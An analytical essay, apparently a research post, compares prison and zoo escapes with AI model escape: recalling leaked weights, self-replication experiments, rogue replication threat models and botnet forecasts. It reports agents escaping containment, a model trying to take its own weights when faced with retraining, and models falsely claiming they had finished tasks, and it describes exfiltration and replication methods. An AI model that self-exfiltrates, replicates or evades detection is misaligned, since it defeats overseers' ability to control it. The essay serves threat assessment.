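Zoos often get a more direct test of a repair, because the animal that escaped goes back into the repaired enclosure. Ben, a four-year-old Andean bear at the Saint Louis Zoo, escaped on 7 February 2023 by tearing apart the clips that held steel mesh to a door frame. He was out for about 90 minutes, according to the Associated Press' *St. Louis Zoo bear has second brief escape from enclosure*. The zoo added stainless steel clips with a tensile strength of 450 pounds. On 23 February Ben, who weighed about 300 pounds, broke those too, and keepers found him about 100 feet away.

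The enclosure had opened in 2014, met the standards of the American zoo association and the federal government, and held several other bears without trouble. After the second escape the zoo consulted outside bear specialists and stopped trying to make the mesh stronger. The Saint Louis Zoo's *Andean Bear Ben to Move to New Home* (2023) announced that Ben would go to a zoo in Texas whose bear habitat had a moat instead. Recapture mattered here, unlike in Blake's case, because if Ben had disappeared after the first escape, the zoo would have believed that its new clips worked. Those clips might have held every other bear.

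In 1986 Evelyn, a gorilla at the Los Angeles Zoo, got over a 12-foot wall by jumping on a male gorilla's back. According to Discover Magazine, keepers raised part of the wall, but she found a weak spot elsewhere and used the same male to climb over it. The keepers had fixed only the place where she got out, so her method still worked wherever the wall was lower.

The orangutan Ken Allen escaped in a different way almost every time. Live Science's *On the Lam* dates his three escapes from the San Diego Zoo to 13 June, 29 July and 13 August 1985. The first time, he climbed a wall. The third time, he tossed a crowbar that keepers had left in his pen to another orangutan, Vicki, who used it to open a window. A higher wall would not have prevented that escape. Evelyn, too, had once climbed out using handholds left after renovations, and the Long Island macaques had crossed their moat on a forgotten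 plank fifty years earlier. Together, the three cases suggest that zoos should check an enclosure after people have worked in it, though each zoo might have put its own case down to bad luck. They also suggest that zoos were slow to learn from one another.

### Learning without an escape

British guidance asks zoos to run four escape drills a year, at least two of which must simulate the escape of a dangerous animal, as BBC Science Focus notes. Councils can make these drills a condition of a zoo's licence. Buckinghamshire Council's *Animal Licensing Policy* requires zoos to record and regularly review their drills, and to report a real escape within 24 hours.

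American zoos that want accreditation must run at least four emergency drills a year, according to ASIS International's *How Zoos Respond When a Dangerous Animal Escapes*. At the Denver Zoo, staff meet after each drill or incident to discuss what went wrong. Sometimes they find that a mechanical fault slowed them down and have it repaired. The armed team at the Columbus Zoo practises in empty animal buildings to learn which way the doors open and how the locks work.

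Such drills start with the animal already loose, so they mostly test the response to an escape. They can reveal a jammed gate or a slow radio call, but probably not that a bear can snap a 450-pound clip. Many British zoos also hold too few drills. *Up to Standard?* found this problem in 41 percent of inspection reports, compared with 36 percent in an earlier study covering 2014 to 2019. The samples differ, so the increase does not prove that zoos got worse, but there is no sign of improvement. *Up to Standard?* comes from staff at the Born Free Foundation, a charity critical of keeping wild animals in zoos, but government-appointed inspectors made the judgements it counted.

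### What the loop needs

A prison or zoo can learn from a failure only if it survives and is still in charge afterwards, even if people are hurt. In 2007 a jaguar attacked a keeper at the Denver Zoo and both died, but the zoo survived and could learn from the attack. Its director of public safety told ASIS International that the response team takes its work seriously "because we've seen the outcome".

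Prisons and zoos also have to notice an escape to learn from it. As an adolescent, Ken Allen sometimes unscrewed the bolts of his cage, went out, and closed it again before the keepers arrived in the morning. Mitchell came back from the pub, and Sweat was back in his cell after each of his 85 nights. All three got out repeatedly while their keepers had no reason to think anything was wrong. A low count of escapes may therefore reflect good security or poor observation.

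Escapes show a pattern only when there are enough of them. In England and Wales, very few Category A prisoners, those whose escape would be most dangerous, have escaped, so the prison service can't learn much about holding them from their escapes alone. It has to rely on inspections, failed attempts and escapes by less dangerous prisoners. These help to the extent that they reveal the same weaknesses a Category A prisoner could exploit.

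Learning from an escape requires a correct explanation of the failure, which is easier to find when witnesses talk. Learmont advised against a disciplinary inquiry at Parkhurst because he feared it would break the staff's resolve and thought it could achieve little. Howard accepted the advice but removed the head of the prison service the same day.

Finally, the next escaper should be no more able than the last. This is mostly true in prisons. The American researchers found that many escapes were opportunistic and that even planned ones were often not very complex, so a measure that stops this year's escapers will probably stop next year's. Learmont saw an exception in criminals' growing access to explosives and weapons, and Ben was an exception among bears. With AI, the next escaper may usually be more able than the last, since developers keep releasing more capable models.

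Even where all these conditions hold, keepers may learn little from an escape. The security manual at Parkhurst and the search rules at Clinton existed before anyone escaped, and the Home Office was already working on prisoner categories when Blake climbed the wall. These escapes mainly showed officials that staff were ignoring the rules, or gave ministers a reason to spend money on a known problem. The second premise therefore overstates how much of the knowledge came from escapes. It is more accurate about why people acted, so anyone who expects AI developers to be secure without a run of escapes needs some other reason to think that they will follow their own rules.

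The table sorts the main lessons by what the keepers needed in order to learn them.

| Lesson | Example | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Back up the wall with alarms, patrols and lights | Mountbatten's perimeter measures | Many observed escapes, though not recapture |
| Sort inmates by risk | Security categories in England and Wales | Many observed escapes to judge who is likely to try; neither to judge the harm |
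| Search bags and cells, and count inmates properly | Clinton | Neither, since the rules existed; recapture probably revealed how long the counts had failed |
| Guard against corrupt staff | Joyce Mitchell's smuggled tools | Neither; one escape and the staff who remained were enough |
| Deal with the reasons people leave | New Zealand's interviews; the American study of 503 incidents | Recapture for the interviews; many observed escapes for the pattern |
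| Fit the enclosure to the individual | Ben's move from mesh to a moat | Recapture, which let the same animal test the repair |
| Hold drills | Four a year in British and accredited American zoos | Neither |
| Prepare the pursuit | Radio links to the police; zoo response teams | Recapture, since a pursuit is useful only if the escapee can be caught or stopped |

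## Why copied model weights cannot be recalled

The third premise is that nobody can recall copied weights. Jan Leike made an early version of this claim while he worked at OpenAI, in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*. He wrote that exfiltration is "likely impossible to reverse" because the model or a person can very easily make copies and backups, and it is very hard to find and secure all of them.

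Leike did not think the loss had to be catastrophic, partly because he expected an escaped model to fall behind newer ones. His claim that escape is irreversible holds up well for copies that have been outside for days, but less well for the first minutes or hours after an escape.

### Four tasks

To recall copied model weights, someone has to find each copy, identify it as the lost model, gain legal or technical access to the machine that holds it, and confirm that no other copies remain. A recall can fail at any of these steps.

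A copy is hard to find because the developer no longer sees what the model does. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could find and ban people who misused its model Claude because Claude runs on a system that Anthropic oversees. When people run a model on their own hardware, its maker has much less insight into what they do with it. A copy that is stored but not running is even harder to find, because it answers no requests and uses no chips. Investigators would have to rely on network logs, informants or luck.

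Identifying an exact copy is easy. Software can calculate a short fingerprint from any file, and identical files have identical fingerprints. But changing one number in the file changes the fingerprint, and retraining the model changes many. Investigators would then have to compare the suspect model's structure and behaviour with the original's, which they could probably do if they could examine the suspect model. Goedecke, in *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, imagines an AI that publishes its own weights under the name of a made-up laboratory, so that hosting companies rush to offer the new model. He expects the real developer to work out what happened before long, because the technical details would look familiar. If the holder has encrypted the file, however, investigators have nothing to compare.

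In Goedecke's scenario, the developer knows exactly which model it has lost and still can't get it back. If American law forbids hosting the model, he argues, someone will host it in another country. An American host would have to obey an American court order, but a complete recall needs the cooperation of every holder or of a government with power over them. Prisoners can also reach a country that won't return them, as George Blake did when he escaped to Moscow. But a model can be copied, so someone holding it in Moscow can send a copy to London and still keep their own.

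Confirming that no copy remains may be the hardest task, because a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that nothing is left. Suppose investigators think there is a 50 percent chance that a thief made a second copy, and their search would find such a copy nine times in ten. If they find nothing, the chance that a second copy exists falls to 0.05/0.55, or about 9 percent. A second, equally good and independent search would reduce it to about 1 percent. But searching the same networks twice does not make the searches independent. Repeated searches of those networks would miss a disk that had never been connected to them, so investigators could easily underestimate the chance that a copy remains.

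A similar problem arises even when nobody has reported a theft. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, *But have the weights left the server* demanded that OpenAI show independent experts that no copy of the model was running on someone else's computer. Commenters replied that such a copy was very unlikely, since the weights were probably on separate, better-guarded machines, and one called the request a non-sequitur. The author agreed that a copy was unlikely but thought OpenAI should still have to rule it out. The author also doubted that logs would be enough, because someone might have tampered with them and OpenAI was relying heavily on AI to investigate.

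Confirming that no copy of the weights has left the developer's network is much easier than confirming that every copy has been recovered, because the developer only has to check its network's exits. Once a copy is outside, investigators have to check every machine that has held one, and most of those machines belong to other people.

### The chance of finding every copy

If n copies of the weights have escaped and a search finds each one independently with probability q, the chance of finding them all is qⁿ.

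| Copies outside (n) | q = 0.9 | q = 0.99 | q = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 37% |

Even a search that finds 99 percent of copies would miss, on average, ten out of 1,000. For searchers to have a 95 percent chance of finding all 1,000, their chance of missing any given copy would have to be no more than about 1 in 20,000.

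Recalling copied model weights would require recovering every copy, because a single surviving copy preserves everything the model could do, and its holder can make another thousand copies from it. Prisons have never had to meet this standard. In Peterson's study of American escapees, a recapture rate of 91 percent would leave about 55 of the 610 at large after a year, but each of them could do only what one person can do. Recovering 91 percent of a model's copies might still help to keep the number of running copies low, but it would be almost useless as a recall.

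The formula assumes that the copies are recovered independently of each other, which is often wrong. If all the copies are stored with one cloud provider, a single court order may reach all of them or none. The chance of a complete recall is then close to q, so with q at 0.99 it is about 99 percent for 100 copies, rather than the 37 percent the formula gives. The chance of finding no copies also rises, from practically nothing to about 1 percent.

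The chance of a complete recall can also be lower than qⁿ. A holder who hears that the police have seized one server may move the remaining copies, so each success makes the next less likely. In an extreme case, a holder with 100 copies always keeps exactly one out of reach, so the searchers find 99 percent of the copies every time but never complete the recall.

Some copies are also much easier to find than others, and the chance of finding all of them can't exceed the chance of finding the best-hidden one. A thousand copies on commercial servers may be less of an obstacle than one disk in a safe. If weights spread widely, a few hosts would probably hold large clusters of copies, and other copies would be scattered in private hands. The simple formula would then exaggerate the difficulty of clearing the clusters, but clearing them would still leave the private copies.

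### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later someone posted a link to the entire package on the message board 4chan. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, the package contained four models, the largest with 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). At two bytes per parameter, all four would take up well over 200 gigabytes.

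The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to each other, so no single company can take the file down. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and that people could soon download the model through several torrents. Someone proposed adding the link to Meta's own page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Meta tried to have the copies on ordinary websites removed. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face to remove the model, and Hugging Face complied. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also warned users not to upload the weights, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Two weeks later Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about one repository, or project folder, and said most of the other users' copies of it infringed Meta's rights in the same way. GitHub applied the notice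 to all 403 repositories in the network.

The GitHub notice shows how much it helps when copies share a host. Meta got 403 copies removed with one letter. If it had needed to win 403 independent cases, with a 99 percent chance of success in each, it would have had less than a 2 percent chance of winning them all. But GitHub removed only copies of a script for downloading the weights from elsewhere. This did not affect the copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

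Those copies stayed in use. In AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024), Ladish, a security researcher, recalled that the weights were "out and about" when his group set out to test whether someone could cheaply undo a model's safety training. He also thought the leak was predictable, because Meta had given thousands of researchers access.

The LLaMA leak is good evidence that takedown requests can't recall a popular file, but weaker evidence about what a determined government could do. Meta sent copyright notices, and the people spreading the model had little to fear. Meta also had less reason to care after July 2023, when it released a successor, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed many commercial uses. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a dangerous model, the authorities would presumably search much harder, and there might be far fewer copies to find. But the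 thieves would be trying to hide their copies, while the people who spread LLaMA advertised theirs.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* that by then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. This is close to a worst case for recall, because Microsoft had told the public where to find the file. A secretly stolen copy might stay on one server for longer.

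### Large files and the first few hours

The upload caps that Redwood Research counts on could delay a theft by months. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. If its developer let only 10 gigabytes a day leave the servers that hold the weights, copying them out would take 200 days. A commenter on *But have the weights left the server* says leading laboratories already limit outgoing data this way. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) warn in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression weakens this defence by making the weights easier to smuggle out.

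A limit on outgoing data also works only inside the developer's network. Once the weights are on another server, whoever controls that server can send them on at full speed. A connection of one gigabit per second would carry the same 2 terabytes in about four and a half hours, and one ten times as fast would take less than half an hour. The size of the files therefore gives some reason to think a developer could stop the first copy from leaving, but little reason to think it could retrieve the copy later.

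Recall is most plausible early, during the short period when the only outside copy is on a known server. The developer's logs may show where the copy went, and the hosting company could then freeze the server and check its records for large outgoing transfers. If there were none, and nobody could have altered the records, the developer would have good reason to think it was again the only holder of the weights.

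Everyone involved would have to act within hours, and companies have often taken much longer to understand a breach. OpenAI took days to notice that its agents had escaped in July 2026. Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), the company initially reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. On 9 November it confirmed that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts (*Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, Claims Journal, 2026). It is unclear whether "incomplete" means that the models were still in training or that parts of the files were missing. Either way, anyone who took them had a month to make more copies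 before Fireworks told the public.

Early recall requires no new technology, but a developer would need an alarm that goes off during the transfer and hosting companies that had agreed in advance to freeze a server at short notice. The record of 2026 gives little reason to assume these preparations would be in place.

### Making stolen weights useless

Fireworks revoked compromised credentials and tightened its security in response to the breaches, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Notion, a customer, disconnected from Fireworks and deleted its data there. Revoking a stolen password works however many times the thief has copied it, because the password is useful only while the owner's computers accept it. But a thief can run copied weights without the owner's permission, and deleting the company's file has no effect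 on the thief's copy.

Encryption could make weights behave more like passwords. The developer stores the weights in encrypted form, and a separate server releases the key only after checking that the machine is approved and running approved software. The machine's chips then decrypt the weights in protected memory that its other programs can't read. A thief who copies the stored file can't use it without the key.

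If someone steals the encrypted file, the developer can encrypt its original with a new key and destroy the old one. This makes every stolen copy useless, including copies nobody knew about, as long as the old key never leaked. The copies are still outside the developer's control, so this isn't a recall, but the developer doesn't have to find them, and the chance of success doesn't fall as their number grows.

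Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has sold hardware for this since its H100 generation, under the name "confidential computing". It is less clear how thoroughly the leading developers use it for their most capable models. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that the overall security of OpenAI and Anthropic was at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, which noted that Reuters could not verify this. A company at that level can repel ordinary attacks but is exposed to espionage by the most capable states, as Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* explains. Anthropic acknowledged that it needed to invest more against such attackers, while OpenAI said that it had many layers of protection.

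A stolen file may also outlast its encryption. Spies sometimes collect encrypted data hoping to read it when they have better technology, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later", and they could do the same with weights. According to Daily Sabah, the American National Security Agency warned in the same week that unpublished discoveries by AI companies threatened encryption, although officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Delaying decryption by several years would still help a lot if the model was obsolete by the time anyone could run it.

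A more ambitious idea is to alter the weights so that they give sensible answers only when combined with a secret built into particular chips. A thief would then need those chips as well as the file. The technique is much less mature than encryption. Researchers have tried versions on small models, but no leading developer appears to have announced a frontier model that uses it. A capable thief might also be able to repair the altered weights by retraining them.

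Both methods assume that the thief gets only the protected file. An insider who can read the weights after the chips unscramble them could copy them in usable form, and so could an AI agent with enough access to the machines that run it. The developer also has to add the protection before the theft, because it cannot encrypt a usable copy that someone else already holds.

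## Whether an escaped model could keep running

Copied weights do no harm until somebody's hardware runs them. If an escaped model soon had nowhere to run, it would matter much less that nobody can find every stored copy. To keep running, the model would have to buy or steal access to enough chips and avoid detection by people who would shut it down.

### Hardware for a frontier model

Goedecke doubts that a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, could survive in hiding. Before large language models, he writes, people who worried about containing an AI pictured an ordinary program that could copy itself to a few hacked servers and run unnoticed in the background. Anthropic's Claude Mythos would instead need perhaps twenty or thirty Nvidia B300 chips. Few data centres could host it, and it would occupy hardware worth millions of dollars, so somebody would notice.

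Goedecke's figure of 20 to 30 B300 chips is a guess. The chips have to hold all the model's weights in memory, and each has 288 gigabytes, so that many could hold roughly 3 to 4 trillion parameters at two bytes each. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters would fit on seven chips, or on two if someone compressed each parameter to half a byte, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Any model also needs working memory, but a copy that worked only for itself could probably manage with fewer chips than a commercial service, which answers many customers at once.

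Renting chips is also much cheaper than buying them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for two H100s, an earlier Nvidia chip, at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, twenty to thirty chips would cost about $440,000 to $1.05 million a year, and B300s would cost more. The owner of hijacked chips will notice that they are busy with work nobody ordered, but a cloud company has much less reason to check what a paying customer is running.

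Goedecke thinks an escaped model might get around the problem because people would host it willingly. In his scenario, the model is released under a made-up laboratory's name, and companies such as Fireworks and Together provide the chips because a strong new open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, can attract tens of millions of users. An unknown laboratory would look a little suspicious, but DeepSeek was not well known before its first open release. The new instances would not remember escaping or need a common plan, but they would tend to think like the original. They would also have time to reflect while writing code for customers, which Goedecke compares to a person holding down a job.

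This route requires hiding where the model came from instead of hiding the hardware. That may be easier at first, but it can fail all at once when the real developer recognises its model. The model still has to get its own weights out, which Goedecke considers the hardest part.

The hardware objection has little force if a foreign intelligence service steals the weights. The service would want to run the model and could probably supply the chips, so the model would not have to earn money or deceive a cloud provider. The service would control the model, at least at first, and whether it escaped again would depend on how well the service could confine it.

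### Money and stolen access

In November 2024 METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. It considered agents that operate outside human control, acquire resources and evade shutdown. METR found no decisive barrier to such agents multiplying to a large scale, although its researchers disagreed about how likely this was. The argument was mostly about future systems, because the models of 2024 could not complete all the steps.

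The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested the steps separately. Its *RepliBench*, published in 2025, has 20 families of tasks covering four abilities: obtaining model weights, getting money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. AISI ran the tasks in a sandbox with simulated banks, cloud companies and people.

The best of the seven models AISI tested scored above 50 percent in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds only 7 percent of the time can reach 50 percent. This standard may be fair for tasks an escaped model could retry, such as renting a server, but it is too generous for tasks where the first failure could alert the developer, such as smuggling out weights.

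The models were good at navigating cloud companies' websites, choosing suitable machines and sending cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They all failed an identity check that required a selfie and a matching picture of a forged identity card, and AISI concluded that models would have trouble using the ordinary financial system without human help. But it expected models to do better on this check soon, because better image generators had come out since the test. The models also struggled to set up lasting copies and to get weights past realistic defences.

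AISI treats failure on the component tasks as more informative than success, because a model that can't do all of them probably can't replicate on its own, but a model that can do each of them might still fail to combine them. The scores may understate what models could do, though, since they occasionally claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, or refused to continue after noticing they were in a simulation.

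An agent that steals computing power doesn't have to pass an identity check. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a December 2025 study in which scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba said that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining earns little money on most hardware, but an agent with access to a computer can do it without identifying itself.

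The amount an escaped model has to earn depends heavily on its size. Air and colleagues ran two smaller open models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, on a single A100 chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. That comes to about $9,000 to $18,000 a year, which one successful fraud could cover.

### Copying a model onto another machine

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the steps from break-in to working copy together in each run. They told an agent to break into a second machine and install a model and its harness there, then let it work without intervening. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

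Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, or 81 percent, excluding four runs in which it refused the task. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to about 72 percent. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 runs and refused another 46. The researchers gave both models the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, to install in place of their own, which they could not reach.

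The open models copied themselves less reliably. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen succeeded in 9 of the 47 runs it did not refuse, and the newer Qwen3.6-27B in 16 of 48. The larger model gained full control of the target in 64 percent of those 47 runs, so it often broke in but then failed to install a working copy. Air and colleagues attribute most of the late failures to slow transfers and to agents running out of room for text, so a better harness might raise the success rate even with the same model.

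In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the copy in Finland made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped it while the last copy was still working.

A long unbroken chain is still unlikely at the success rates in the main experiment. For the larger Qwen model, these were 19 percent for the first copy, 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third, again without refusals. With one attempt at each step, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three. An escaped copy could make many attempts, but each failure might also lead to its discovery.

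The rates also come from machines the researchers designed to be easy to enter. Each had one known type of weakness and none of the defences that companies normally add. The agent knew which machine to attack, and that machine had the right chips. Outside the test, it would have to find servers that were reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough. Air and colleagues did not test this search, which they think is probably the main bottleneck.

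The progress between models is easier to interpret than any single success rate, because all the Claude models faced the same task. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs. Opus 4.6 came out nine months later. Casanova-Mazet, who commented on the study for Live Science, called this progress the "genuinely new" part.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in his newsletter another study that suggests Palisade's result was not a fluke. The agent in that study found weaknesses about 80 percent of the time, exploited them in about 53 percent of those cases, and then copied itself in 88 percent of the cases where the exploit worked, using ready-made tools. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 37 percent for the whole attack.

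None of this shows that a model would try to spread without instructions. Air and colleagues cite AISI's finding that no model in its evaluations had spontaneously tried to replicate itself, even though measured ability to do so rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. They also cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests. It then tried to take its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in the control condition. The attempts therefore seem to depend on particular circumstances, which a developer could create by accident.

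Once a copy is installed, it has to stay unnoticed. Moving the 122-billion-parameter model meant sending about 119 gigabytes, and running it uses chips that might otherwise be idle. Anyone who looks can see both, but both are normal in a company that works with AI. Air and colleagues point out that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because the 10 days cover intrusions of every kind, and owners of expensive chips probably watch them more closely than office computers.

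### Cheap television boxes

Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, asked whether a model could run on hardware that almost nobody monitors. They work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models. They considered household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android television boxes, which often have poor security. A model spread over such devices would be hard to shut down because no single company or building hosts it.

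The researchers first showed that the hardware could run a fairly capable model at all. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, they split Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open Google model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 boxes costing about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second, so a 1,000-token reply would take about 43 minutes.

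In another experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, had to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types, from small hobby computers to data-centre chips. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech report on the study, adds that the model's success rate rose from 45 percent to between 61 and 84 percent when it could pass notes from one generation to the next. Ordinary malware can't adapt to an unfamiliar device this way, because its author has to prepare it for each kind in advance.

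The replication test used eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud, each with an entrance deliberately left open. An open model called GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and was too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device it reached. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread. Tom's Hardware concludes, correctly, that Anthropic has not shown a small model replicating itself across consumer hardware.

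The only open model that completed the sequence was therefore about 25 times as large as the 30-billion-parameter models that Zhou and Freeman regard as small. They expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The projection uses an index of general capability, which is a reasonable guide, but small models might improve more slowly at long sequences of steps than at the tests in the index.

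Even a small model that could do everything needed to copy itself would spread slowly. Anthropic estimates that, at the speed of the television boxes, the 9-billion-parameter model would take 28 to 51 hours to set up a copy, and the 26-billion-parameter model would take 71 to 150 hours. An ordinary computer worm can reach tens of thousands of machines in minutes.

Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agents' work, even at 28 hours per device, but copies working at the same time would finish much sooner. Two million devices in groups of 15 could hold about 133,000 copies of the larger model. Growing from one copy to that number would take 17 doublings, or 7 to 15 weeks at 71 to 150 hours per doubling. This assumes that every attempt works, nobody removes any copies, and breaking in takes no time, so the spread would take longer in practice,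 but not thousands of years.

A stronger reason for doubt is that such a network would have little computing power. Anthropic chose two million devices because that is roughly the peak size of Kimwolf, a real botnet (a network of hijacked machines under common control). Anthropic estimates that the 133,000 copies together would do about as much work as 40 H100 chips. A company could rent the same capacity for $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give. The copies would also send each other a lot of data, which would help defenders find them.

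Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes Zhou and Freeman's description of a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices, but they also mention a model that breaks into data centres quickly and one that cheats people out of computing credits. Those two models would have far better hardware, and more people would be trying to get it back.

### Which of these would be an escape

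The experiments involve several kinds of model, and most of the copies were not copies of the agent that made them.

| Agent | What it installed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | An open Qwen model | 81% of runs without a refusal |
| GPT-5.4 | An open Qwen model | 33% of runs without a refusal |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% of runs without a refusal |
| GLM-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | All eight simulated devices in four of five trials |

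The important case for the comparison with prisons is a frontier model whose own weights leave its developer, because only then does something once confined get out. No experiment in the table tested this, and no such escape is publicly known. The model would have to get past the developer's defences and then find the chips that Goedecke describes. His objection makes a secret, self-supporting escape look unlikely with the hardware of 2026. The objection is much weaker if a company or government wants to run the model, and it weakens further as people learn to get similar abilities from smaller models.

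The weights of small open models are already legally available on the internet, and anyone can run them. If such a model began to spread by itself, that would be a new danger, but the model would not have escaped from anyone's custody, so better confinement at OpenAI or Anthropic would not have prevented it.

A frontier agent could still achieve something similar to an escape by installing an open model elsewhere, as Opus 4.6 did when instructed to. Suppose an agent breaks out of a test, puts an open model on a stranger's server and leaves it notes on what to do. The agent's developer could stop the agent and would still have sole control of its weights. But the weaker open model would remain on the server with the agent's plan, and the developer would have no way to shut it down.

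An agent can also run on hijacked AI services without having its own weights. In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an agent that criminals had built to do this. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Symantec's researchers captured the agent's complete instructions that summer, using a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Its operators had designed it to look for exposed AI services, use them for its reasoning at their owners' expense, and take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. It had about 74 tools for carrying out attacks, including stealing passwords and installing software to mine cryptocurrency.

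The decoy did not run the attackers' tools, so the instructions show what the agent's builders intended, not how well it worked. Symantec found none of the individual techniques new, but the design avoids the hardware problem because the agent needs no chips of its own. If one service cuts it off, it can look for another, though it depends on always finding an exposed service that runs a model good enough for the job. People built and released this agent, so it had never been confined either.

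### Amodei's botnet

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered a more capable version of the swarm of agents that had attacked Hugging Face in July. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, he wrote that such agents might be able to seize the whole internet with a lasting botnet within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027). He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

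IBTimes UK reports that unnamed cybersecurity experts questioned this because the internet is fragmented and an AI-run botnet would need a lot of resources. It adds that an attacker could do great damage without controlling the whole internet, by disrupting a few companies that banks and airlines depend on.

Anthropic's figure of 40 H100s and the forecast by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, concern different things, so they don't contradict each other. Most machines in a botnet could run ordinary malware and take orders from agents on better hardware, without running a model themselves. Kimwolf reached about two million devices without carrying model weights, so size alone does not make Amodei's forecast surprising.

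It is harder to see how the botnet would persist. The agents in July ran on OpenAI's machines, so a botnet they left behind could not have adapted to its defenders once OpenAI stopped the agents. To keep directing it, the agents would need somewhere else to run. They could steal their own weights, hand control to a smaller open model, or move to hijacked services. The first requires a theft that nobody is known to have achieved, and the other two would probably leave a less capable swarm than the one Amodei has in mind. So his forecast depends on rapid progress in more than hacking.

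Researchers could help settle the disagreement by measuring how often agents succeed against realistic copies of company networks, with normal defences, when they have to choose their own targets. If the 81 percent success rate fell to 1 or 2 percent there, Amodei's dates would look much too early, while a rate of 30 percent would support him.

Whether an escaped model could keep running also depends on how many servers on the internet have both enough memory for a capable model and a weakness an agent could exploit. Air and colleagues say that the share of internet-facing servers with suitable chips is still small, but they give no figure. A few hundred vulnerable servers could support a swarm that is a nuisance, but many companies working together could probably remove it.

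Researchers could also measure how long a stolen copy runs before the owner of the hardware notices. If a copy usually lasts ten days and can make another in an hour, detection would hardly slow its spread, but if owners of expensive chips notice within the hour, most copies would be shut down before they could make another.

Anthropic could repeat its eight-device test with a model of 30 billion parameters or fewer running on the devices themselves. Success would remove the main objection from Tom's Hardware, but the question of speed would remain. AISI could test current models on its identity check, then let them try to earn enough in a simulated economy to rent computing power for a year. In 2025 that check was the clearest barrier to a model renting computing power, and the image generators that AISI expected to weaken it have had more than a year to improve.

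## Removing copies faster than they spread

Even if nobody can recall copied weights, defenders might be able to suppress an escaped AI by shutting down running copies faster than they multiply. Success would depend on the rates of shutdown and copying, and on how many copies are running when defenders start.

### The birth-death model

Biologists use the birth-death model to estimate whether a small population will survive, and the same calculation works for software that copies itself. Suppose each running copy makes new copies at an average rate b, and defenders remove each copy at an average rate d. If d is at least as large as b, the population will eventually die out. If b is larger, the population will tend to grow, but it may still die out by chance while it is small.

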